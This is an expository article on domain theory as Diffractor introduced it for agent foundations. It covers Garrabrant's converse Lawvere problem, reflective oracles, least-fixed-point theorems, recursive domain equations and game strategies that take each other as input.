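# Diffractor's introduction to domain theory and its use for inframeasures

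## The problem of agents that take each other as input, 2017–2018

Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that gives meaning to recursive definitions, which define an object in terms of itself. It works with "information states", partial results ordered by how much information they carry. In 2019 Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published *A Brief Intro to Domain Theory* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety. The post condenses five chapters of lecture notes for people in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical descriptions of idealized reasoning agents. Diffractor had in mind two-player games in which one player's strategy may depend on the other's, which may in turn depend on the first's. It is hard to say what space such strategies belong to. The forum's *Domain Theory* page now lists the post with later ones on inframeasures, a kind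 of generalized belief to which Diffractor applied domain theory in 2021.

### One agent observing another

Two years before the post, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the difficulty into a precise question in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017). He considers an agent that chooses between two actions and may randomize. Its behavior is the probability, a number in [0,1], that it takes the first action. A policy is then a function from the agent's possible observations to [0,1]. If each agent observes only one other agent, and X is the space of all agents, then every agent in X has a policy that is a function from X to [0,1].

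Garrabrant wanted the map from agents to policies to be continuous, so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in what it does. He also wanted it to be surjective, so that every continuous policy belongs to some agent. The converse Lawvere problem is therefore whether there is a topological space X (a set with just enough structure to say which functions are continuous) that maps continuously onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0,1].

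A commenter pointed out that requiring continuity rules out some best responses. In Matching Pennies, a player who wants to match an opponent should play heads for certain if the opponent's probability of heads is above 1/2, and tails for certain if it is below. That policy is discontinuous at 1/2, so no agent in X can play it.

### Why the diagonal argument does not settle it

Cantor seems to have answered the question in the nineteenth century. His argument applies if we replace [0,1] with {true, false} and ignore continuity. Suppose a map e assigns to each x in X a function e(x) from X to {true, false}, and let g(x) be the opposite of e(x)(x). Then g differs from e(x) at the input x for every x, so e misses g. Since this holds for any e, no set maps onto the space of its own true-or-false functions.

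In 1969 William Lawvere identified what makes this work. His theorem says that if some e maps A onto the functions from A to B, then every function f from B to B has a fixed point, an input x that f returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives the theorem with a proof of a few lines. The function that sends x to f(e(x)(x)) goes from A to B, so it equals e(a) for some a. Applying both functions to a gives e(a)(a) = f(e(a)(a)), so e(a)(a) is a fixed point of f. The argument holds in any cartesian closed category, which is roughly any setting where function spaces behave as they do for sets.

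Cantor's theorem follows from the contrapositive. Negation on {true, false} has no fixed point, so the surjection cannot exist. No such surjection exists for the circle either, since a rotation can move every point. Garrabrant therefore suggested a quick test for any construction of X. If it would work just as well with a circle in place of [0,1], it must contain a mistake.

The argument doesn't apply to [0,1] itself, because every continuous function f from [0,1] to [0,1] has a fixed point. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so by continuity it is exactly 0 somewhere in [0,1]. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A discontinuous function may have no fixed point. For example, the function that equals 1 when x ≤ 1/2 and 0 when x > 1/2 has none, so if X had to cover discontinuous policies as well, Cantor's argument would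 rule it out immediately.

Garrabrant's second motivation was to connect two families of results. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Löb's theorem and the proofs that certain programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma all derive from Lawvere's fixed-point theorem. The proofs that Nash equilibria and logical inductors (idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements) exist use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and its relatives. A space X of the kind Garrabrant asked for would connect the two families by making the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem follow from Lawvere's. Qiaochu Yuan had asked the same question three years earlier for that reason.

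### What the partial results rule out

Garrabrant first asked for something stronger, a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse), but Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. In Lawvere's proof the fixed point comes from the element a. With a continuous inverse, a would vary continuously with f, which would give a continuous rule for picking a fixed point of every continuous f on [0,1]. No such rule exists. If f shifts every number up by a tiny amount t, cutting off at 1, its only fixed point is 1, and if it shifts every number down by t, cutting off at 0, its only fixed point is 0. These two functions get arbitrarily close as t shrinks, so the rule cannot be continuous. The argument does not rule out a surjection, because a surjection may offer many choices of a and no continuous way to choose among them.

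David Simmons, in the comments under Garrabrant's post, excluded all locally compact Polish spaces as candidates for X. Polish spaces, the separable spaces whose topology comes from a complete metric, matter here because they have a good notion of computability. Simmons's proof constructs a policy that needs more precise input than the agent-to-policy map can deliver. In his example with binary sequences, there are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no policies that depend only on the first n bits of their input, so a single map that covers them all has to read at least 2^n bits of the agent. In January 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier hoped that the real line with the natural numbers removed would work, excluded manifolds and countable unions of manifolds. His theorem covers every space that is a countable union of compact pieces and in which convergent sequences determine the topology.

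In 2020 Rupert McCallum announced that such an X did exist, and proposed the set of all binary strings of length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. Alex Mennen found a problem, and McCallum made two different claims in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere* (2020). He claimed that no X works if the function space has a suitable topology at all, but that the surjection does exist if the same set of agents carries two topologies, a finer one when the agents act and a coarser one when others observe them.

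Neither claim is safe to rely on. The proof of the first needs a continuous map from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in a model of RCA₀, a weak system of arithmetic that allows roughly only computable constructions. No such map exists for the interval, although *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) cites a result of Orevkov's that gives one for the square. On the interval, either f fixes some rational number, or f(x) − x is positive or negative at every rational x. In the second case, a program can determine the sign, and repeated halving then computes a fixed point.

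The second claim has a worse problem. To use Lawvere's proof, McCallum needs the diagonal function d(x) = e(x)(x) to be continuous in the coarser topology. But that topology makes the set of agents a generalized Cantor set, so if d is continuous, the set can be split into two disjoint open pieces, with d below 2/3 on the first and above 1/3 on the second. The function that is 1 on the first piece and 0 on the second is continuous and never equals d. If it were e(x) for some agent x, it would equal d at x, so it is not in the range of e.

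McCallum submitted an early version to the journal *Geometry and Topology*, but the paper seems to have remained a preprint. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) lists the preprint's extra conditions but does not discuss its topological proofs. Garrabrant's problem therefore still looks open as a question about topological spaces.

### Reflective oracles

In November 2017, Eisenstat answered a related question, with "computable" in place of "continuous". He used a device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced for game theory in 2015.

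A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that flip coins and may consult the same oracle. In jessicata's account (2015, *Forum Digest*), each question is whether program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomize its answer in any way.

The last clause keeps the device consistent. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite, outputting 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so the program would never output 1, a contradiction. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so the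 program would always output 1, again a contradiction. That leaves r = 1/2, which is possible because the oracle can randomize when the probability is exactly 1/2. This is Cantor's diagonal function again, but "opposite" now means the map from x to 1 − x, which has a fixed point at 1/2.

The definition must also cover programs that may never halt. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) requires that for every program and input there be a number q that is at least the probability of output 1 and at most one minus the probability of output 0. The oracle answers yes for thresholds below q and no for thresholds above it. If the program always halts, q is its probability of outputting 1. Otherwise, q determines how the probability of running forever is divided between outputs 1 and 0.

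Eisenstat's "totalizing" lemma turns this into an algorithm. It converts any program into one that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 and 1 each at least as often as the original. The new program keeps an interval that contains q, initially [0,1], and queries the oracle at the midpoint. Then it flips a coin. On heads it stops, outputting 1 if q lies in the upper half and 0 if it lies in the lower. On tails it moves to the half that contains q and repeats. With q = 0.7, the first round contributes 1/2 to the probability of outputting 1, the second contributes nothing because 0.7 is below 3/4, the third contributes 1/8, and the fourth 1/16. The total converges to 0.7. Each round finds the next binary digit of q and halts with probability 1/2, so the program runs forever with probability zero.

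Ordinary computability has no such conversion. If a program could turn every partial program into one that always halts, while leaving alone the programs that already halt, one could list all total computable functions and then use diagonalization to compute a total function missing from the list, which is a contradiction. With the oracle, the list exists. It assigns to each program number i the function that gives, for each input n, the probability that the totalized program i outputs 1 on n. Every function from the natural numbers to [0,1] that some always-halting oracle program realizes is on the list, because totalizing cannot lower that program's probability of either output, and the two probabilities already sum to 1, so they stay the same. The natural numbers therefore map onto all the oracle-computable functions from the natural numbers to [0,1]. This map has the form Garrabrant asked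 for, with program numbers as agents.

Diffractor was referring to this theorem when he wrote in 2019 that reflective oracles had solved the problem. The theorem doesn't answer the topological question, but that may not matter much for a theory of agents, since real agents are programs. It helps less with the second motivation, because Eisenstat's derivation of Brouwer's theorem from his surjection is circular, as he noted. The *existence* proof for reflective oracles already uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's.

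He also expected that one could sharpen the analogy inside a topos, a mathematical universe with its own notion of function. Bauer and Hanson have since built a topos with a surjection of this kind, though they did not use reflective oracles. In their topos, the natural numbers map onto the space of all sequences in [0,1], and Brouwer's theorem follows directly from Lawvere's. Its logic, however, lacks the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice, and the construction again begins with a theorem related to Kakutani's.

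### Reflective oracles since 2024

The original existence proof did not show how to find a reflective oracle. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, though it cannot determine how close its current guesses are. Their proof covered programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to any finite number of outputs.

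Reflective oracles help address the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Players who learn by Bayesian updating should give positive probability to the strategies their opponents follow, but those opponents are also best-responding to their own beliefs, and most classes of strategies do not contain the best responses to their own members. The class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle does contain them. In any computable game, even one whose rules the players do not know at the start, some limit-computable strategies converge to approximate Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a framework for multi-agent learning on the same oracles.

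Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, takes the idea back to prediction by a single reasoner. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by mixing all computable hypotheses, with more weight on the shorter ones. The mixture is harder to compute than the hypotheses in it, and this remains true when the hypotheses can use an ordinary oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts, so one can build new hypotheses from its forecasts. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor learns partial regularities. If every even bit copies the bit before it, the predictor learns this pattern even when the odd bits follow no computable rule, which standard Solomonoff induction can fail to do.

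### The suggestion of domain theory

Comments on Garrabrant's post had already suggested the other approach. One commenter, crediting Yuan, recommended domain theory because it contains spaces that are homeomorphic to the space of their own continuous self-maps. Another explained how such a space might help. Suppose f is a continuous map from X onto the space of continuous functions from X to X. Suppose also that [0,1] is a retract of X, meaning that there are continuous maps s from [0,1] to X and r from X to [0,1] with r(s(t)) = t for every t. Then each x in X determines a policy r∘f(x) from X to [0,1]. Every continuous policy q from X to [0,1] can be obtained this way, because s∘q is a continuous function from X to X and therefore equals f(x) for some x, which gives r∘f(x) = r∘s∘q = q.

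The argument is correct, but [0,1] is not a retract of any of the usual domains. These domains have a least element, bottom, which represents no information, and the only open set that contains bottom is the whole space. Let r be a continuous map from such a domain to the ordinary interval. For any ε > 0, the points that r sends to within ε of r(bottom) form an open set containing bottom, so this set is the whole domain. Hence r is constant and cannot be a retraction onto [0,1]. To use domain theory on Garrabrant's problem, one has to replace the ordinary interval with a space that also has elements representing partial information about a probability.

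## Order, continuity and least fixed points in the 2019 post

The lecture notes behind Diffractor's post are *Domain Theory*, a handbook chapter by Samson Abramsky and Achim Jung (1994). The notes start from recursive definitions, which have the form X = ...X.... The right-hand side is a function f applied to X, so giving the definition a meaning requires a fixed point of f. No single method can find a fixed point for every function on ordinary sets or topological spaces, because many of these functions have none. Domain theory restricts both the spaces and the functions so that such a method exists, and the first half of the post explains these restrictions.

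### Information states

A partial order on a set is a relation ≤ with three properties: x ≤ x for every x; if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z; and if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y. Two elements may be incomparable. In domain theory, x ≤ y means that y carries all the information in x and perhaps more. The least upper bound of a set of elements, if there is one, is the least informative element that carries all the information in the set's members.

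The post's first example is an order with three elements in the shape of a V, one at the bottom and two incomparable ones above it. We can read them as the states of a yes-or-no question, with "no answer yet" at the bottom and "yes" and "no" above it. The upper two have no common upper bound, since no state combines them. Adding a fourth element above both turns the V into a diamond, in which every subset has a least upper bound.

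Domain theory requires least upper bounds only for directed sets, which are nonempty sets in which any two elements have an upper bound inside the set. It does not require them for all sets, because contradictory pieces of information may have no upper bound. A partial order in which every directed set has a least upper bound is called a dcpo (directed-complete partial order). Every finite partial order is a dcpo, since a finite directed set has a greatest element. The natural numbers in their usual order are not a dcpo, because the whole set is directed but has no upper bound. Adding an element ω above every number makes the order a dcpo.

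Diffractor also requires a bottom element ⊥, which Abramsky and Jung leave optional. It usually stands for a computation that runs forever. A commenter illustrated this for programmers with lazy languages such as Haskell, where a list of numbers holds unevaluated expressions, some of which may loop forever when evaluated. Such an expression is a bottom. A piece of data Y lies below X if replacing some parts of X with bottoms gives Y. The lists (1, ⊥, 3) and (1, 2, ⊥) are incomparable, but both lie below (1, 2, 3). Every function in the language becomes total, since a call that loops returns bottom. The commenter added that the picture is more awkward for strict languages, which evaluate a function's arguments before calling it and so can't pass a bottom as an argument. Languages in which every program halts don't need it.

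*Getting a fix on fixpoints* (ezyang, 2010) explains that even ω has a counterpart in Haskell. A program can build a natural number by applying a successor operation S to another one. The partial values ⊥, S⊥, S(S⊥) and so on mean "at least 0", "at least 1", "at least 2". Their least upper bound is an infinite number, from which a program can keep removing an S forever.

### Approximation

Least upper bounds alone would allow limits that have no real connection to the elements below them, so the post adds a second requirement. An element x *approximates* y, written x ≪ y, if every directed set whose least upper bound is at or above y already contains some element at or above x. In other words, one cannot build up to y without reaching x. In the natural numbers with ω on top, every number approximates ω, but ω does not approximate itself, because the numbers below it form a directed set that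 has ω as its least upper bound but does not contain it. Elements that approximate themselves, such as 5, are *compact*.

A dcpo is *continuous* if every element is the least upper bound of the elements that approximate it. The post's example of a dcpo that is not continuous is two copies of the natural numbers "glued together at infinity", with a single ω above both. The number 3 in the left chain does not approximate ω, because the right chain is a directed set with least upper bound ω and none of its elements lies above the left-hand 3. The same argument applies to every number in either chain, so nothing approximates ω, and ω is not the least upper bound of its approximants. Abramsky and Jung attribute this to the two chains sharing a limit, which cannot be seen from the order among the numbers. If each chain has its own limit, with a further element above both limits, the dcpo is continuous.

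Diffractor says that x ≪ y means x < y in the interval [0,1] with its usual order, but this fails at 0. A directed set is never empty, so it always contains an element at or above 0, and therefore 0 ≪ 0. In general, a bottom element approximates every element, including itself.

The other slip is in the definition of a continuous dcpo. Abramsky and Jung require the approximants of each element to form a directed set, whereas the post wrongly says that this follows from their having the right least upper bound. For a counterexample, take a grid with infinitely many rows and columns, and order the following sets of cells by inclusion: the empty set, each single cell, the first n rows for each n ≥ 1, the first n columns for each n ≥ 1, and the whole grid. If a directed set has the whole grid as its least upper bound but does not contain it, it must include the first n rows for arbitrarily large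 n, or the first n columns for arbitrarily large n. Either way, some member contains any given cell, so every single cell approximates the whole grid. The first n rows do not, because the whole grid is also the least upper bound of the sets of columns, and no finite number of columns covers even one row. The same argument rules out the first n columns. The approximants of the whole grid are therefore the single cells and the empty set. Their least upper bound is the whole grid, but they do not form a directed set, because two different cells have no upper bound among them. The first n rows and the first n columns are likewise the least upper bounds of the cells they contain, so this order is continuous by the post's definition but not by Abramsky and Jung's.

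Neither slip affects the fixed-point theorem, which doesn't use approximation at all.

### Scott continuity

A function f between dcpos is Scott-continuous if it is monotone, meaning that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), and preserves the least upper bounds of directed sets. The second condition means that, for any directed set A, applying f to the least upper bound of A gives the same result as applying f to each element of A and then taking the least upper bound.

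Computable functions satisfy both conditions. A program that receives more information about its input may produce more output, but it cannot take back what it has already produced, so the function is monotone. For the other condition, suppose the program produces some piece of output when its input is the least upper bound of A. By then it has run for finitely many steps and read only a finite part of the input. Some element of A already contains that part, so the program produces the same piece of output on that element.

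A monotone function on the natural numbers with ω on top can fail the second condition. Let f(n) be "no answer" for every number n, and let f(ω) be "yes". This f is monotone, since "no answer" lies below "yes", but the least upper bound of all the f(n) is "no answer" rather than f(ω). To compute f, a program would have to recognize ω. In ezyang's Haskell version, it can only remove one S after another, and no finite number of removals shows that the S's will never run out. Markakis calls such failures a "jump at infinity" in *Denotational Semantics*, his Cambridge lecture slides for 2025–26. His example is checking whether an infinite sequence consists entirely of zeros, where a program can answer "no" as soon as it finds a 1 but can never answer "yes".

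Scott continuity does not guarantee computability, although ezyang presents it as a condition that does. A counterexample uses the natural numbers with no order among themselves and a bottom element, ⊥, below them all. A directed set here has at most two elements, so every function that sends ⊥ to ⊥ is Scott-continuous. But no program can compute the function that also sends n to 1 if the nth program halts and to 0 if it doesn't. Abramsky and Jung say only that continuity is a "qualitative approximation to computability", and that it is much easier to check. Diffractor wrote in the post that he was still learning how to get from domains to explicit computable rules.

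Scott continuity is also continuity in the ordinary topological sense, for a suitable choice of open sets. A set is Scott-open if it contains everything above each of its members and if, whenever it contains the least upper bound of a directed set, it also contains some element of that directed set. The tutorial *Part 1: Domain Theory Basics* (2026) describes the open sets as "observable properties", those that a computation reveals at some finite stage. The first condition implies that the only open set containing ⊥ is the whole domain, which is the fact that ruled out [0,1] as a retract.

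### The least-fixed-point theorem

Every Scott-continuous function from a domain to itself has a fixed point that lies below all its other fixed points. The proof shows how to construct this fixed point.

Begin with ⊥ and apply f repeatedly. Since ⊥ is below everything, ⊥ ≤ f(⊥). Because f is monotone, we can apply it to both sides to get f(⊥) ≤ f(f(⊥)), and then again, and so on. The result is a chain

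⊥ ≤ f(⊥) ≤ f(f(⊥)) ≤ f(f(f(⊥))) ≤ ...

A chain is a directed set, so this one has a least upper bound m. By Scott continuity, f(m) is the least upper bound of f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), f(f(f(⊥))) and so on. This is the same chain without its first term, ⊥, and dropping the smallest term doesn't change the least upper bound, so f(m) = m.

The post stops there and doesn't show that m is the least fixed point, but Abramsky and Jung do. If x is any fixed point, then ⊥ ≤ x, so f(⊥) ≤ f(x) = x, so f(f(⊥)) ≤ x, and so on up the chain. Thus x is an upper bound of the chain, and since m is the least upper bound, m ≤ x.

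Monotonicity is enough for a least fixed point to exist, but the chain's least upper bound might be below it. Take the natural numbers with ω above them and one more element, ω+1, above that. Let f add 1 to every number, send ω to ω+1 and leave ω+1 where it is. The chain 0, 1, 2, ... has least upper bound ω, but the only fixed point is ω+1. Scott continuity rules this out, so applying f finitely many times always gets arbitrarily close to the least fixed point.

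The standard application is to recursive programs. The factorial function satisfies the equation g(n) = 1 if n = 0, and g(n) = n · g(n − 1) otherwise. The right-hand side turns any partial function g into another partial function, and partial functions form a domain in which larger functions extend smaller ones to more inputs. The bottom element is the function defined nowhere. Applying the right-hand side to it once gives a function defined only at 0, applying it twice gives one defined at 0 and 1, and applying it k times gives one that is correct on every input below k. The least upper bound of these functions is the factorial function.

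Some recursive equations have many solutions, and *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2024) explains why the least one is the right choice. For example, every function satisfies g(x) = g(x). A program with that definition would call itself forever, which matches the least solution, the function that is defined nowhere. This solution contains only the information that all the solutions share. The nowhere-defined function also satisfies g(x) = g(x) + 1, which has no solution among ordinary functions on the integers.

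The least fixed point also depends continuously on f. Here f ≤ g means that f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x. For each n, the map that takes f to the nth term of its chain is Scott-continuous, as Abramsky and Jung prove by induction on n. The map that takes f to its least fixed point is the least upper bound of these maps, and a least upper bound of Scott-continuous maps is Scott-continuous.

### Fixed points on the unit interval

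One reader asked in the comments whether the theorem applies to the real numbers or a subset of them. It doesn't apply to the real numbers in their usual order, because they have no least element, and the function x → x + 1 has no fixed point. The interval [0,1] in its usual order is a domain with 0 as its bottom, so the theorem applies to some functions on it. For p → 1/4 + p/2, the chain is 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, with least upper bound 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover p → 1 − p, because that function reverses the order. The usual order also represents information poorly, since a probability of 0.9 is no more informative than one of 0.2.

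Intervals work better. Abramsky and Jung mention a model of the real line whose elements are closed intervals, ordered by reverse inclusion. For probabilities, we can use the closed subintervals of [0,1]. The element [a, b] means that the probability is between a and b, inclusive, so a smaller interval gives more information. It can also stand for the whole set of those probabilities, as in Diffractor's later work. The bottom element is [0,1], which gives no information about the probability. The maximal elements are the single points [p, p], which correspond to ordinary numbers. The least upper bound of a directed set of intervals is their intersection, which is never empty.

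Any continuous function g from [0,1] to itself extends to these intervals by sending each one to the set of values that g takes on it, which is also a closed interval. This extension is Scott-continuous, so the answer to the reader's question is yes for every such g, as long as one accepts an interval as the fixed point.

For p → 1/4 + p/2, the chain begins with [0,1], [0.25, 0.75] and [0.375, 0.625]. The width halves at each step, and the intervals intersect in the single point 0.5. The function p → 1 − p sends [0,1] to itself, so the chain stays at [0,1], and the least fixed point is [0,1], which carries no information. The point 0.5 and every interval centered on it are also fixed points, but the theorem gives the least informative one. A reflective oracle given the same function returns 1/2.

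The function p → 1 − p causes the trouble because it preserves distances, not because it reverses direction. The function p → 3/4 − p/2 also reverses direction, but it shrinks distances. It produces exactly the same intervals as p → 1/4 + p/2 and ends at 0.5.

The least fixed point of the extension contains the exact fixed points p that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, because each [p, p] is a fixed point of the extension and the least one lies below it. But the least fixed point may be a much wider interval than any [p, p].

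In exchange, the least fixed point can be found by a rule that varies continuously with g. Eisenstat's argument about small shifts rules out such a rule for exact fixed points. If g shifts points up by t, the chain is [0,1], [t,1], [2t,1] and so on, ending at the point 1. If g shifts points down, the chain ends at the point 0. If g shifts nothing, the least fixed point is [0,1], which gives no information and avoids a jump from 0 to 1. Scott continuity permits this because every open set that contains [0,1] also contains the points 0 and 1.

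## Spaces defined in terms of themselves in the 2019 post

The second half of the post applies the fixed-point theorem to whole domains. The unknown X is now a domain, and the equation has the form X ≅ F(X), where F is a construction such as "all Scott-continuous functions from X to X" and ≅ means that the two sides are isomorphic (have the same order structure). Diffractor still starts with the least informative object, applies F repeatedly and takes a limit, which now requires counterparts of the relation ≤, the least upper bound and Scott continuity.

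### Placing one domain inside another

The counterpart of ≤ is an embedding-projection pair, which consists of continuous maps e from D to E and p from E to D, with p(e(x)) = x for every x in D and e(p(y)) ≤ y for every y in E. The first condition means that E contains an exact copy of D. The second means that mapping an element of E to D and back may lose information but cannot add any.

For example, let D be the V-shaped domain of answers to one yes-or-no question, and let E be the domain of pairs of answers to two such questions. Then e(x) = (x, ⊥) leaves the second question unanswered, and p(x, y) = x drops the second answer. Each map determines the other, because for any pair z in E, p(z) must be the greatest x with e(x) ≤ z.

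The bilimit is the counterpart of the least upper bound. Take an infinite sequence of domains D₀, D₁, D₂, ..., each embedded in the next. An element of the bilimit is a sequence (x₀, x₁, x₂, ...), with xₙ in Dₙ, where each entry projects down one stage to the entry before it. If Dₙ contains the possible answers to the first n questions, such a sequence amounts to an infinite list of answers. Each stage contains only lists with finitely many answers, and the bilimit adds their infinite limits. Every element of the bilimit is the least upper bound of its projections to the finite stages, which in this example are the list's truncations.

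The construction F must be a functor, meaning that it acts on maps as well as domains and preserves composition and identity maps. It must also turn embeddings into embeddings. Diffractor calls F continuous if applying it to the bilimit of a sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … gives the bilimit of F(D₀), F(D₁), F(D₂), ….

### Function spaces

It is not obvious that function spaces meet these requirements. Suppose that D embeds in D′ by the pair (e, p), and E in E′ by the pair (e′, p′). To embed [D→E] in [D′→E′], we must turn a function f that takes inputs from D into one that takes inputs from the larger domain D′. The embedding e is no help, since it goes from D to D′. But p goes from D′ to D, so we can project the input, apply f and embed the result, which gives e′∘f∘p. In the other direction, a function g from D′ to E′ becomes p′∘g∘e. These two operations form an embedding-projection pair:

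p′∘(e′∘f∘p)∘e = (p′∘e′)∘f∘(p∘e) = f

e′∘(p′∘g∘e)∘p = (e′∘p′)∘g∘(e∘p) ≤ g

The post does not prove that the function-space functor is continuous, but the argument is short. Let B be the bilimit of the Dₙ, and let rₙ be the map that projects B to Dₙ and embeds the result back in B. These maps increase with n, and their least upper bound is the identity. Projecting a function g in [B→B] to [Dₙ→Dₙ] and embedding it back gives rₙ∘g∘rₙ, and the least upper bound of these functions is g. By a lemma of Abramsky and Jung, [B→B] is therefore the bilimit of the [Dₙ→Dₙ].

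Another problem is that elements of the function space between two domains may lack good approximations, even though the space always has least upper bounds of directed sets. Abramsky and Jung give the negative integers, a dcpo without a bottom, as an extreme case. No function from the negative integers to themselves approximates any other. For any two such functions f and g, there are functions that agree with g on −1, −2, ..., −n and fall below f everywhere further down. The least upper bound of these functions over all n is g, yet none of them is at or above f.

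One therefore has to work within a class of domains closed under function spaces and bilimits. Diffractor recommends the *bifinite* domains, which are the bilimits of finite partial orders with a bottom.

### The fixed-point theorem for domains

Let I be the domain with a single point. There is exactly one embedding of I in F(I), which sends the point to ⊥. Applying F to this embedding gives an embedding of F(I) in F(F(I)), and so on. The result is a sequence of domains

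I, F(I), F(F(I)), F(F(F(I))), ...

with a bilimit B. Since F is continuous, F(B) is the bilimit of F(I), F(F(I)), F(F(F(I))) and so on, which is the same sequence without I. Dropping the first term does not change the bilimit, because the later entries of a compatible sequence determine the first one. Hence F(B) ≅ B.

This solution is also the least, in the sense that it embeds in every other solution. If E ≅ F(E), then I embeds in E, so F(I) embeds in F(E) ≅ E, and so on through the sequence. These embeddings agree with one another, so the bilimit embeds in E too.

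If F(X) = V × X, where V is the three-element domain of answers, the first four stages have 1, 3, 9 and 27 elements. B is then the domain of infinite lists of answers.

### Models of the lambda calculus

The classical application is to the lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which every expression is a function that can take any expression as input, including itself. A model of it needs a space X ≅ [X→X]. The only set that satisfies this is a single point, because a set with more than one element has more functions to itself than elements. Dana Scott found a larger solution in 1969 by allowing only continuous functions.

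The theorem as stated gives a one-point solution instead of Scott's. There is only one function from a one-point domain to itself, so every stage and the bilimit have one point. nLab's *reflexive object* calls this solution degenerate. To get a larger one, Diffractor starts from two points, ⊥ below ⊤, and chooses an embedding by hand. We can send each point to the constant function with that value, and project each function f to f(⊥). The first three stages then have 2, 3 and 10 elements, and the bilimit is a model of the full lambda calculus.

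Another option is to change the equation to X ≅ [X→X]⊥, where the subscript means adding a new bottom below everything else. Starting from one point, the stages grow as follows:

- The one-point domain has 1 function to itself, and the new bottom makes 2 elements.
- A chain of 2 elements has 3 order-preserving functions to itself, and the new bottom makes 4.
- Those 4 elements form a chain, which has 35 order-preserving functions to itself, and the new bottom makes 36.

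Abramsky had shown that the bilimit models the *lazy* lambda calculus, in which evaluation stops as soon as an expression takes the form of a function. The extra bottom represents expressions that never reach that form. The function that loops on every input is already in that form, so it is different from the extra bottom.

Grodin (2023), in *Recursive Types via Domain Theory*, gives a programming example of a space defined in terms of itself. Languages such as Haskell and OCaml let programmers declare a type C whose values are functions from C to {0, 1}. Cantor's theorem shows that no set can satisfy this definition. A programmer can write a function that applies its argument to itself, then pass that function to itself. The resulting program runs forever, so the domain for C has to allow for computations that return no answer.

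### Two strategies that take each other as input

Diffractor's own example is a pair of equations for a two-player game with two actions:

A ≅ [B→A] ⊕ V

B ≅ [A→B] ⊕ V

The symbol ⊕ joins two domains at their bottoms. The top two elements of V now represent the actions "cooperate" and "defect". A strategy in A is therefore an action, an endless loop (⊥), or a function that takes the opponent's strategy and returns another strategy in A. We can extend the theorem to several equations at once by applying it to pairs of domains.

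At the start, A and B have one element each. The next stage is V, with 3 elements, because the only function between one-point domains merges with ⊥. The stage after that contains the order-preserving functions from V to V. Nine of these send ⊥ to ⊥ and can send each action to any of the three elements. The other two return the same action for every input, including ⊥. The function that sends everything to ⊥ merges with ⊥. The remaining 10 functions, the two actions and ⊥ make 13 elements.

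By monotonicity, any of these functions that returns "cooperate" on ⊥ must return "cooperate" on every input. A strategy therefore cannot cooperate by default and defect only when its input is "defect", nor can it act on the fact that its opponent is looping.

Playing a against b means repeatedly feeding the strategies to each other. In each round, a becomes a(b) if it is a function, and b likewise becomes b(a), while actions stay as they are. A player who never reaches an action gets ⊥. For each n, the map from the two strategies to the actions reached by round n is Scott-continuous. These maps increase with n, so the map to the final outcome is continuous too.

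Suppose the players copy each other. The two equations mirror each other, so each strategy in B has a counterpart in A. Let a be the function that takes each strategy in B to its counterpart in A, and let b be the function that takes each strategy in A to its counterpart in B. Then a and b are each other's counterparts, so a(b) = a and b(a) = b. Nothing changes from one round to the next, and both players loop forever.

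Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would also each be consistent with copying. The method picks the least informative consistent outcome, (⊥, ⊥). It gives the same result when a copier meets a player who does the opposite of their opponent, although no pair of actions is consistent in that case. The outcome ⊥ therefore doesn't distinguish between a game with several solutions and one with none.

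A commenter on Diffractor's later post *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* did not mind mirror strategies looping, and suggested storing each strategy together with the expression that defines it. A strategy could then cooperate if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of that strategy cooperate, by Löb's theorem. But the strategy's behavior depends on how its opponent is written, which an element of A or B does not record.

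The outcome can also depend on the order of play, which the 2019 post does not specify. Let a be the function that always returns "cooperate". Let b return "cooperate" if it reads the plain action "cooperate", ⊥ if it reads ⊥, and "defect" if it reads anything else. If both players update at once, b defects because it reads a function, but if a updates first, b reads an action and cooperates. Diffractor's later post raises the same problem for a related hierarchy of strategies, where two players at the same level can reach actions in two ways that may give different results.

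### Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy

Diffractor compared the pair of equations to the "metathreat hierarchy", which Kosoy (2015) built from similar functions in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*. In the two-player case, a level-0 strategy is an action. A level-(k+1) strategy takes the opponent's level-k strategy and m coin flips, and returns a level-k strategy for the player. Without the coin flips, this is almost how each stage of A and B arises from the previous one, and the bilimit removes the need to choose a level.

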